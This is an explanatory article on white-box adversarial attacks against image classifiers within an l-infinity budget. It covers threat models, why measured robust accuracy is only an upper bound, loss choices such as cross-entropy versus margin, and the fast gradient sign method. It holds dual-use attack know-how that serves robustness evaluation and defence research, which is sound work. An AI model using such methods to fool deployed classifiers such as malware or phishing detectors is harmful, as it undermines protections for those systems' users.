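# White-box attacks within an l-infinity bound, and how model engineers use them to measure the worst case

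## The attacker's knowledge, the size limit and the loss

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels an airliner when noise too faint to see is added. A white-box attack is a method of finding such inputs with full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Much of the research on these attacks limits the alteration with the l-infinity norm, which caps the change to any single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel. The engineers who build a model already have full access to it, so they can run white-box attacks to estimate how badly it performs on slightly altered inputs.

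The problem is older than modern neural networks. Researchers fooled simple spam filters with doctored messages in 2004, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency, NIST (2025). In 2013, Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently found an efficient way to search for adversarial examples using the model's gradients. Szegedy's group showed that the method worked on deep networks for image recognition, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

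### What a classifier computes

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. That makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A classifier for CIFAR-10 is a function f that takes these numbers, written x, and returns ten raw scores called logits, one per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

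To turn logits into probabilities, one raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the top probability to about 0.99995, which makes the model look far more certain but doesn't change any of its predictions.

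The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class y. The loss rises as this probability falls, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.61 at 0.01.

In training, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. An attack uses the same loss but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The training gradient therefore has one entry for every weight, while the attack gradient has one for every colour value in the image, which makes 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Each entry in the attack gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that colour value rises.

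For cross-entropy this input gradient has a simple form, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out:

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

A small step along the gradient lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the logits of the wrong ones, with more weight on the wrong classes that already have a fair probability. If the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, however, then p_y − 1 and every other pᵢ are close to zero. Floating-point rounding can then make the gradient exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to move in, even though there may be an adversarial example very close to the image.

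### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

A claim that a model is robust can't be tested without a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for people who test defences. They argue that without it, either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one would. An attacker with no restrictions could flip bits in the stored weights or replace a photograph of a pig with one of an airliner, and no defence of the kind discussed here could prevent either.

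An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong class counts as a success, or targeted, where the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so an engineer who only wants to know whether the model can fail will count both. Some applications call for a narrower goal. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs being classified as harmless, and may not care about harmless programs being classified as malicious.

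NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including any defences. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge and usually sends inputs and reads the outputs, which may be scores, probabilities or only the final label. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the real target, where they often work too. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know a model's architecture but not its weights.

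An attacker who has the weights can compute all 3,072 entries of the gradient exactly with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Without the weights, an attacker who changes one colour value at a time needs thousands of queries to estimate the gradient at a single point. More efficient black-box methods need far fewer queries, and NIST notes that recent ones often need fewer than 1,000 in total. Worst-case tests in this field still assume full access, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy about how it works.

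Most papers limit the attacker to "small" changes to a genuine input, which requires a definition of "small". These changes are meant to leave the input's true class the same, so that any change in the model's prediction is a mistake.

### The l-infinity ball

Write δ for the list of changes to an image, one number per coordinate. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest of these changes, ignoring signs:

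‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

The l-infinity ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the attacker's budget. The ball is a box, because each coordinate can change by up to ε in either direction independently of the others. All of them can therefore change by the full ε at once.

An altered image also has to be an image. Its values must stay between 0 and 1, so the true search region is the overlap of the ball with the valid range, which Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, call the effective threat model. For the l-infinity norm the overlap is easy to handle. A colour value of 250 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can fall by 8 steps under a budget of 8/255 but can rise by only 5. An attack can enforce this by cutting each coordinate back to its own interval. (The l1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes, is more awkward, and that paper shows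 that earlier l1 attacks missed part of the region by treating the two limits one after the other.)

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which means eight steps of brightness out of 255. That sounds like very little, and for one colour value it is. But there are 3,072 of them. At a corner of the box, where every coordinate has moved by the full budget, the ordinary straight-line distance from the original image (the l2 distance) is

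ε × √d = 0.0314 × √3072 ≈ 1.74

By comparison, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust models, uses an l2 budget of 0.5. A corner of the l-infinity box is about three and a half times that far from the original image. But the l2 ball allows a change of 0.5 to one colour value if all the others stay the same, which is 16 times what the l-infinity limit permits. Neither region contains the other, so a score under one limit can't replace a score under the other.

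The box also holds too many images to check one by one. Under this budget, a colour value well inside the valid range can take 17 whole-number levels: the original, eight above and eight below. With 3,072 such values, there are 17 to the power 3,072, or roughly 10 to the power 3,780, different images around a single photograph. Checking them all would find the worst case, but this is impractical, so an attack has to search for it.

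Budgets vary with the dataset. Croce and Hein list 0.3 for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The MNIST budget is about 76/255, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. Researchers chose these values so that no allowed change should alter an image's true class, an assumption that needs to be checked separately. Under the rules that Carlini and colleagues propose, an adversarial example at 16/255 doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255, though it may be well worth knowing about.

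### Two measures of the worst case

With the region fixed, a definition of the worst case follows. The worst-case loss of a model is

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation in the formula is the attack. For one image x with correct class y, it finds the allowed change that makes the loss L as large as possible. The E, for expected value, then averages this maximum loss over images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred their account of both attack and defence on this quantity in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An engineer who looks for the weights that make the whole expression small is doing adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images.

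The alternative measure turns the question round. It has no fixed budget, and asks for the smallest change that causes an error:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min ‖δ‖∞ such that the predicted class of x + δ is not y ]

A large average smallest change is good for the defender. The smallest change for each image also gives more information than a pass or fail at one budget. If an image first fails at 5/255, it counts as safe at 4/255 and broken at 8/255, so the distances for the full set of images give the share that survive at every budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that evaluators should report this share as a curve across all budgets, because the curves of two models can cross. When they moved the budget away from the standard value on ImageNet, all ten models they compared shifted by at least two places in the ranking. Most published scores still use a single budget,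 which is simpler and makes results easy to compare across papers, but "more robust" in such a paper means more robust at that ε.

The simplest choice for the loss L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The worst-case loss is then the share of images that the model misclassifies under at least one allowed change. One minus that share is the true robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change in the ball. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no change. Because the ball includes "no change", an image that the model already gets wrong lowers both accuracies, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

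### How the loss stands in for an error

An attack is ultimately judged by whether the model's prediction is wrong, but it can't use gradients to maximise that score directly. As the image changes, the score stays at 0 until the prediction becomes wrong, then jumps to 1. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so it doesn't show where the jump is. Attacks therefore maximise a surrogate loss, commonly cross-entropy, which is smooth and tends to rise as the model approaches a mistake.

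Cross-entropy loss guarantees a correct prediction below one threshold and a wrong prediction above another. If the loss is below ln 2, about 0.693, the correct class has a probability above one half, so no other class can match it and the prediction is right. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) contains this short proof. If there are K classes and the loss is above ln K, the correct class has a probability below 1/K. The probabilities sum to 1, so some other class must have more than 1/K, and the prediction is wrong. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, derive both limits and show that neither can be improved.

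With two classes, the thresholds coincide, so the cross-entropy determines whether the prediction is right. With ten classes, the prediction may be right or wrong when the loss is between 0.693 and 2.303. With ImageNet's thousand classes, this range extends to 6.908.

An input with a higher cross-entropy loss can be classified correctly while one with a lower loss is misclassified. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) construct such a case in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the ball around an image contains two candidates. For candidate A, the model gives the correct class 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight classes 0.10 each, so the loss is 2.21 and the prediction is correct. For candidate B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so the loss is 0.71 and the prediction is wrong. An attack that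 maximises cross-entropy perfectly will return A and miss the adversarial example.

Robey and colleagues trace the problem to the practice of reusing cross-entropy, a training loss, for attacks. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the model errs, so its average is an upper bound on the error rate. This suits training, because lowering the bound limits how high the error rate can be. But an attacker wants to increase the error rate, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that.

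They recommend the margin instead, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. If the largest margin anywhere in the ball is positive, an adversarial example exists, and if it is negative, none does. (At exactly zero, two classes tie, and authors differ on whether to call that an error.) But on a big network, no practical attack can guarantee that the margin it finds is the largest.

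The choice of loss matters on real models too, not only in the artificial two-candidate example. Croce and Hein ran the same standard attack on 43 models trained to resist l-infinity changes. Switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the margin lowered the average share of test images that the models still classified correctly from 54.84% to 50.42%.

The same mismatch distorts comparisons between models. Suppose one classifier always gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, while a second always gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.55. The first has a higher loss than the second, 1.61 against 0.80, even though the first is always right and the second always wrong. Le and colleagues prove that a model with perfect robust accuracy can likewise have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than a model with almost no robust accuracy.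 They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose order by robust accuracy is the reverse of their order by worst-case cross-entropy. Engineers therefore use the loss to guide the search and check the predicted class to determine whether an attack has succeeded.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack proves that the ball around an image contains an adversarial example, which anyone with the model can check by running it. If the attack fails, there may still be one that the search missed because its steps were too long, it stopped too soon, or the gradient had vanished.

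Croce and colleagues point out that computing the true robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The robust accuracy in a paper or a ranking is therefore the share of images that the model still classified correctly under the attacks someone ran, which is an upper bound on the true figure. Certified accuracy, which counts only images with a proof that no allowed change causes an error, is a lower bound. If an image counts as robust only when every attack fails on it, adding a different attack can lower the score and so tighten the upper bound, but it can never raise the score.

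The robust accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound, and it can exceed the true value by almost 90 percentage points. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, from a 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 93.52% and a robust accuracy of 89.48% under an attack that maximised cross-entropy. Croce and Hein then ran a second attack with the same search procedure and the same budget of 8/255, but with a loss based on differences between logits, and targeted nine wrong classes in turn. Robust accuracy fell to 0.00%, which means the first attack had missed adversarial examples within the budget for about nine in ten test images.

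## Why model engineers test the worst case with full access

Measured robust accuracy can be badly wrong. For one model, it fell from 89.48% to 0.00%. Engineers therefore need a good reason to keep measuring it, and Carlini and colleagues give three in their 2019 guidelines.

The most obvious reason to test the worst case is security. An attacker may gain from making a model fail, for instance by slipping malware past a detector or giving a digital assistant a hidden command. Carlini and colleagues also mention the field's common example of altered road signs that a self-driving car would misread, but note in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm such cars.

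Engineers also test the worst case because a model should be reliable even when no one is attacking it. Real environments disturb a model's inputs in ways that are hard to predict. By searching for the worst disturbance, an engineer learns something about how random disturbances could affect the model.

The last reason is to compare models with people. Machine-learning models match or beat humans on some tasks, yet small changes to the input can reduce their accuracy to the level of random guessing or lower. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways. The comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, and some adversarial examples also fool people who see them only briefly.

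The reason for a test affects its design. A spam filter whose model outsiders can't access needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. But Carlini and colleagues argue that all three purposes require an estimate of how badly the model can fail, so the tester should assume an attacker who will take as long as necessary. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, add that the worst case depends only on the model, while a score under one attack also depends on how good that attack is.

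### Why random tests are not enough

Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. The chance that a million random tests include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or just under 0.1%. The testers would almost certainly see a perfect record, exactly as they would with a system that never fails. For a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, they would need about three billion tests. Carlini and colleagues use the million-test example to argue for attacking the system instead. If a powerful attacker who is trying to cause a failure can't do it, that is strong evidence that chance won't either.

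Failures this rare can still be easy to find on purpose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, where an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model's error rate on random inputs was below one in a hundred million. A million random tests of such a model would have at most about a 1% chance of finding an error. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, gives a more extreme case. Most undefended models get the points that the one-step attack FGSM can reach wrong, but those points take up no volume, so random sampling would practically never land on one.

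The argument only covers disturbances that the attack can produce. A one-pixel sideways shift of a photograph is barely visible, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. A good score inside the l-infinity ball therefore gives no assurance about such shifts. Under the 2019 guidelines, people who test for reliability should make sure that the allowed changes include the disturbances they care about.

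An engineer also can't learn from a successful attack how often the failure would happen by chance. The rate could be one in a billion or one in a trillion. For a system that nobody attacks, that difference may determine whether the failure is worth fixing.

### The case for full access

A worst-case search doesn't strictly require the weights, since an attacker can also search by sending queries. Carlini and colleagues begin their case for full access with Kerckhoffs' principle, the 1883 rule against relying on a secret design. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues also apply the principle to black-box threat models, where the attacker may lack the weights but the defender still shouldn't count on hiding the method of defence.

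Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for every input meet both conditions, as long as the threat model lets the attacker know the distribution they come from. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the output they received.

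Trained weights seem a poor secret by this standard because replacing them means training the model again, which can be expensive. An attacker with a good substitute model may not need to extract the weights.

Randomness makes a defence harder to test because the gradient changes each time the model runs. An attack usually has to repeat each step several times and average the results. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random numbers at one value and attacking that version. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty.

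A model that is robust to a fully informed attacker is also robust to a less informed one. An attacker who has the weights can also do anything a black-box attacker can, so if the best white-box attack can't find an adversarial example in the l-infinity ball, no black-box attack can.

A model that resists black-box attacks may still be vulnerable to white-box attacks. For example, a service might return only a label and ban accounts that send suspicious series of images. Black-box attackers could find it very hard to break, even though most of its inputs have adversarial examples nearby. If the weights leaked, or somebody trained a good substitute, those examples would be much easier to find.

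The implication also requires both attackers to face the same limits. Gilmer and colleagues took a handwritten-digit model from Mądry's group that, at the time, nobody had broken within its l-infinity budget of 0.3. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which changes some pixels by far more than 0.3 but leaves the digit readable. The attack used neither the model's weights nor any knowledge of its training data, and it typically took only six queries to cause an error. The model's white-box score did not apply to this attack because it covered only changes within the 0.3 budget.

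Testing with full access is also practical, because the people who build a model already have its weights, and gradients make the search for a successful attack much faster. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with an l-infinity bound of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues wrote that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks in 2019 could take more than 100,000 queries. They note that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tester has little reason to stop early.

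The model's own engineers also have the working code, so they don't have to rebuild a defence before attacking it. When three researchers re-examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

Engineers who test their own defences have a conflict of interest, though, since they usually want the defence to succeed. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that you are the easiest person to fool. They ask defenders to act purely as attackers once the defence is built, and to release the code and the trained model so that others can try to break it. They estimated that, when they wrote, only one paper re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

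### When a black-box attack does better

The argument from white-box to black-box robustness is sound for the best possible white-box attack, but engineers have to use the attacks that exist. A tester hopes that the numbers will fall in this order:

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the white-box attack ≤ accuracy under a black-box attack

The first inequality always holds, but the second can fail because a white-box attack that follows useless gradients may find fewer errors than a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients. Several defences from 2016 to 2018 looked strong for this reason. Chen and colleagues describe white-box robustness as a conservative lower bound on robustness to less informed attackers, but this is right only if the white-box attack is at least as good as the attacks those attackers would use.

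Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a model appears more robust against a more powerful attacker. It can also happen when a model scores higher against an attacker who will accept any wrong class than against one who needs a particular class. Neither result is possible with perfect attacks, so either one is a sign that the test was incomplete.

Black-box attacks are useful even to engineers who have the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend running attacks that don't use gradients, including one that uses only the predicted label, and transferring adversarial examples from a similar model. They also suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes to each image. All these attacks should succeed less often than the white-box attack.

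Engineers have to compare white-box and black-box attacks image by image. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 60 images out of 100 and a black-box attack breaks 50. The white-box attack breaks more images, as expected, but if it failed on ten of the 50 that the black-box attack broke, it missed at least ten adversarial examples. Together the attacks break 70 images, so the combined robust accuracy is 30%, not 40%. Those ten images are a good place to start looking for the reason the white-box attack failed.

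Engineers can check a test for some mistakes without running a second attack. The attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no model can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy is higher than that, the test contains a mistake.

Engineers can't rely on a single white-box attack to find the worst case. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) took well-known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They ran them on seven datasets, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. How well an attack did relative to the others depended heavily on the data, the model and the threat model. A reader who is told that a model was tested with full access therefore also needs to know which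 attacks the engineers tried and how they adapted them to the defence.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many security practitioners doubt that white-box attacks matter much. At a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, in July 2022, the researcher Kathrin Grosse presented a survey that asked people who work with machine learning whether they secured their systems. Practitioners replied, "Why do so?" Several people from industry at the seminar made the related point that real attackers guess.

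That seminar led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the rest contained decades-old tricks.

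This is decent evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who used gradients well might have produced a page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, and that page wouldn't have been in the sample. The researchers write that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet, and they call for better forensic methods.

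Their other cases show why an attacker might not bother. Facebook's spam detection has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. An attacker has to get past all four layers and receives no immediate answer. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries leaves out the time attackers spend. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that the authors found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

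Gilmer and colleagues had made a broader objection four years earlier. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need changes too small to see, and couldn't find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works on every model and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

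In a "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences lower accuracy on clean images, which makes a system less secure against this attack.

More recent work repeats the objection in particular fields. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Some types of attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted, and academics had carried out others without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. Its input features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each of them freely.

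One argument for testing with full access is that whether a bad input exists matters more than how an attacker finds it. Gradients help a tester find the input quickly, but someone else may find it by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies this argument to its own gradient-based attack. A real attacker could instead make random changes and keep whichever worked best, a technique that software testers call fuzzing. The paper assumes that the rest of the attack would be much the same. It also finds that the gradient is good at identifying the changes that matter, so an attacker without it would probably need more attempts.

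Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based limits don't match real threats well. They argue that the results are still useful because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A model that resists tiny changes may still fail against that attacker, so a bad score is more informative than a good one.

Whether a defence is worth using also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose it lowers clean accuracy by 4 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 46. If all errors are equally bad, the defence is worthwhile once attackers supply more than 4 / (4 + 46), or 8%, of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for a real defence tested with a ten-step l-infinity attack, where the break-even point was 7.1%. A better attack on the defended model would shrink the defence's benefit and raise the break-even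 point. So even an engineer who expects few attacks needs a good worst-case estimate to decide whether to use the defence.

The two camps disagree most directly about weak attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum that gives no assurance against later attacks. For a company deciding what to fix first, Apruzzese and colleagues give better advice, since stopping common, cheap attacks can save money. But the company can't report success against those attacks as worst-case robustness. The objection that attackers with full knowledge are less common has little force against tests done for reliability or research, which don't assume a real attacker.

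### Public weights and official guidance

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and compute its gradients, so attackers have full access to these models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how far the best open-weight language models were behind the best publicly available closed ones on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, had a benchmark score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

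White-box attackers can study open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Services built on downloaded weights are the most exposed, because an attacker can prepare inputs on an identical copy without querying the service. The owner can add filters or retrain the model, but can't make the original weights secret again.

Official guidance covers adversarial examples but doesn't prescribe a worst-case test. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy has separate sections on white-box attacks, black-box attacks and the transfer of adversarial examples between models. The guidance is voluntary, and one of its aims is to standardise the field's vocabulary, which papers use inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "white-box" attacker knows the training data and another whose "white-box" attacker doesn't. A third paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker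 who knows almost everything except the training data.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against adversarial examples, described there as inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't specify a norm, a budget or an attack, so a provider has to choose and justify its own test. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as the National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

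## The fast gradient sign method, 2014

The first attacks on deep image classifiers were slow. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, measured by l2 distance, that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves its answer over many steps, to minimise c‖r‖ plus the loss for the wrong label. They searched for a value of c that kept the change small but still produced the wrong label. This worked for every network and every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten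 digits hard to read, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss near the image as if it were linear. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then for a small change δ

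L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

L(x) is fixed, so the attack only has to find the δ in the l-infinity ball that makes g·δ largest. Because the ball is a box, the attack can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ can't exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Adding up the terms gives

max g·δ = ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁, reached at δ = ε sign(g)

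For example, suppose an input has three coordinates, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and the budget is 0.1. The best change is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.071. The third coordinate moves as far as the first, though it contributes only a fiftieth as much. Under an l2 limit, the best change would be proportional to the gradient, and the third coordinate would hardly move.

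After the attack clips colour values to the valid range, the result still maximises the linearised loss among the allowed inputs. The attack needs only one gradient.

### Why tiny changes add up

Consider a linear score w·x for a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 weights that all have the same size m, some positive and some negative. The gradient of the score is w. An attacker who moves every colour value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

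3,072 × ε × m = 3,072εm

Now replace the attack with random noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each colour value. Each noise value has a variance of ε²/3, so the standard deviation of the shift in the score is

εm × √(3,072 / 3) = 32εm

The attack shifts the score 96 times as far as typical random noise from the same ball, because its 3,072 small contributions all push the same way, while those of random noise mostly cancel. Even a tenth of the attack's shift is 9.6 standard deviations, which random noise would reach less than once in a billion billion tries. The random tests in the previous section were therefore very unlikely to find a failure.

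With d inputs and equal weights, the ratio is √(3d) for any m. It is smaller when the weights differ in size. It would be about 77 for weights drawn from a bell curve, and below 2 if a single weight dominated.

### What it did to the models of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits with the same ε, a softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, had an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, had a lower error rate of 89.4%. But it was more confident when it was wrong, giving its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier.

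On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images at ε = 0.1. Pixel values in the rescaled images had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this budget isn't directly comparable with today's 8/255.

These models had no defence against such attacks, and the fast gradient sign method was among the weakest white-box attacks, since it computed one gradient and took one step.

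### Exact for one model, approximate for the rest

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst case. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where x is the image and b is a constant. The loss always rises as y(w·x + b) falls. The most an attack can lower that quantity is ε‖w‖₁, and FGSM achieves this in one step. The gradient changes in length as x changes, but its signs stay the same, so taking more steps would gain nothing.

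An image is therefore safe from every change in the ball if y(w·x + b) is greater than ε‖w‖₁, and the limits on valid pixel values can only make it safer. For this one model, an engineer can calculate the worst case instead of searching for it.

With ten classes, a single sign step can miss the worst case even when the model is linear, because the cross-entropy loss combines ten scores and usually no single change is the worst for all of them. The exact worst case is still easy to find by attacking each of the nine wrong classes separately. The gap between the score of a wrong class j and that of the correct class y is linear in the input, so an attack can raise it by at most ε‖wⱼ − w_y‖₁.

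In a deep network, the gradient changes across the ball. A ReLU network, whose units output either zero or their input, is piecewise linear, and a full-size step can cross many of the linear pieces. The gradient signs computed at the original image may therefore be wrong by the end of the step.

The step can also be too long. *SORA*, a 2026 paper on training with one-step attacks, attributes this to high curvature along the gradient direction, which can make the loss rise at first and then fall, so that a full step overshoots the worst point. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one can often avoid the problem.

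### Training on the attack, and on noise

Because FGSM took so little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it throughout training. They gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and recomputed the attack as the weights changed. The maxout network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. When an attack succeeded against the trained network, the network still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%.

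To check whether the benefit came simply from seeing altered images, they also trained two control networks on images with random noise of the same size. For one network they added +ε or −ε at random to every pixel, and for the other they added uniform noise between those limits. Under FGSM the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no special training. This fits the 96-fold calculation, because random noise hardly moves the scores and so almost never produces a difficult image for the network to learn from.

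The 17.9% error rate is weak evidence of robustness, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. In the original results, FGSM images made on the network without adversarial training produced an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one. This black-box attack caused more errors than the white-box attack, so white-box FGSM must have missed adversarial examples for at least 1.7% of the test images.

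Later work found a much larger gap. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the accuracy of a network trained on FGSM images fell from 45% to 0.5% under a ten-step attack within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). The network continued to resist FGSM throughout, so an engineer who tested it only with FGSM would have missed the drop.

### The claim that linearity is the cause

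Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets". Almost every image would have a pocket near it, just as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a random test would almost never land in a pocket. Others suspected that adversarial examples arose because deep networks were too non-linear.

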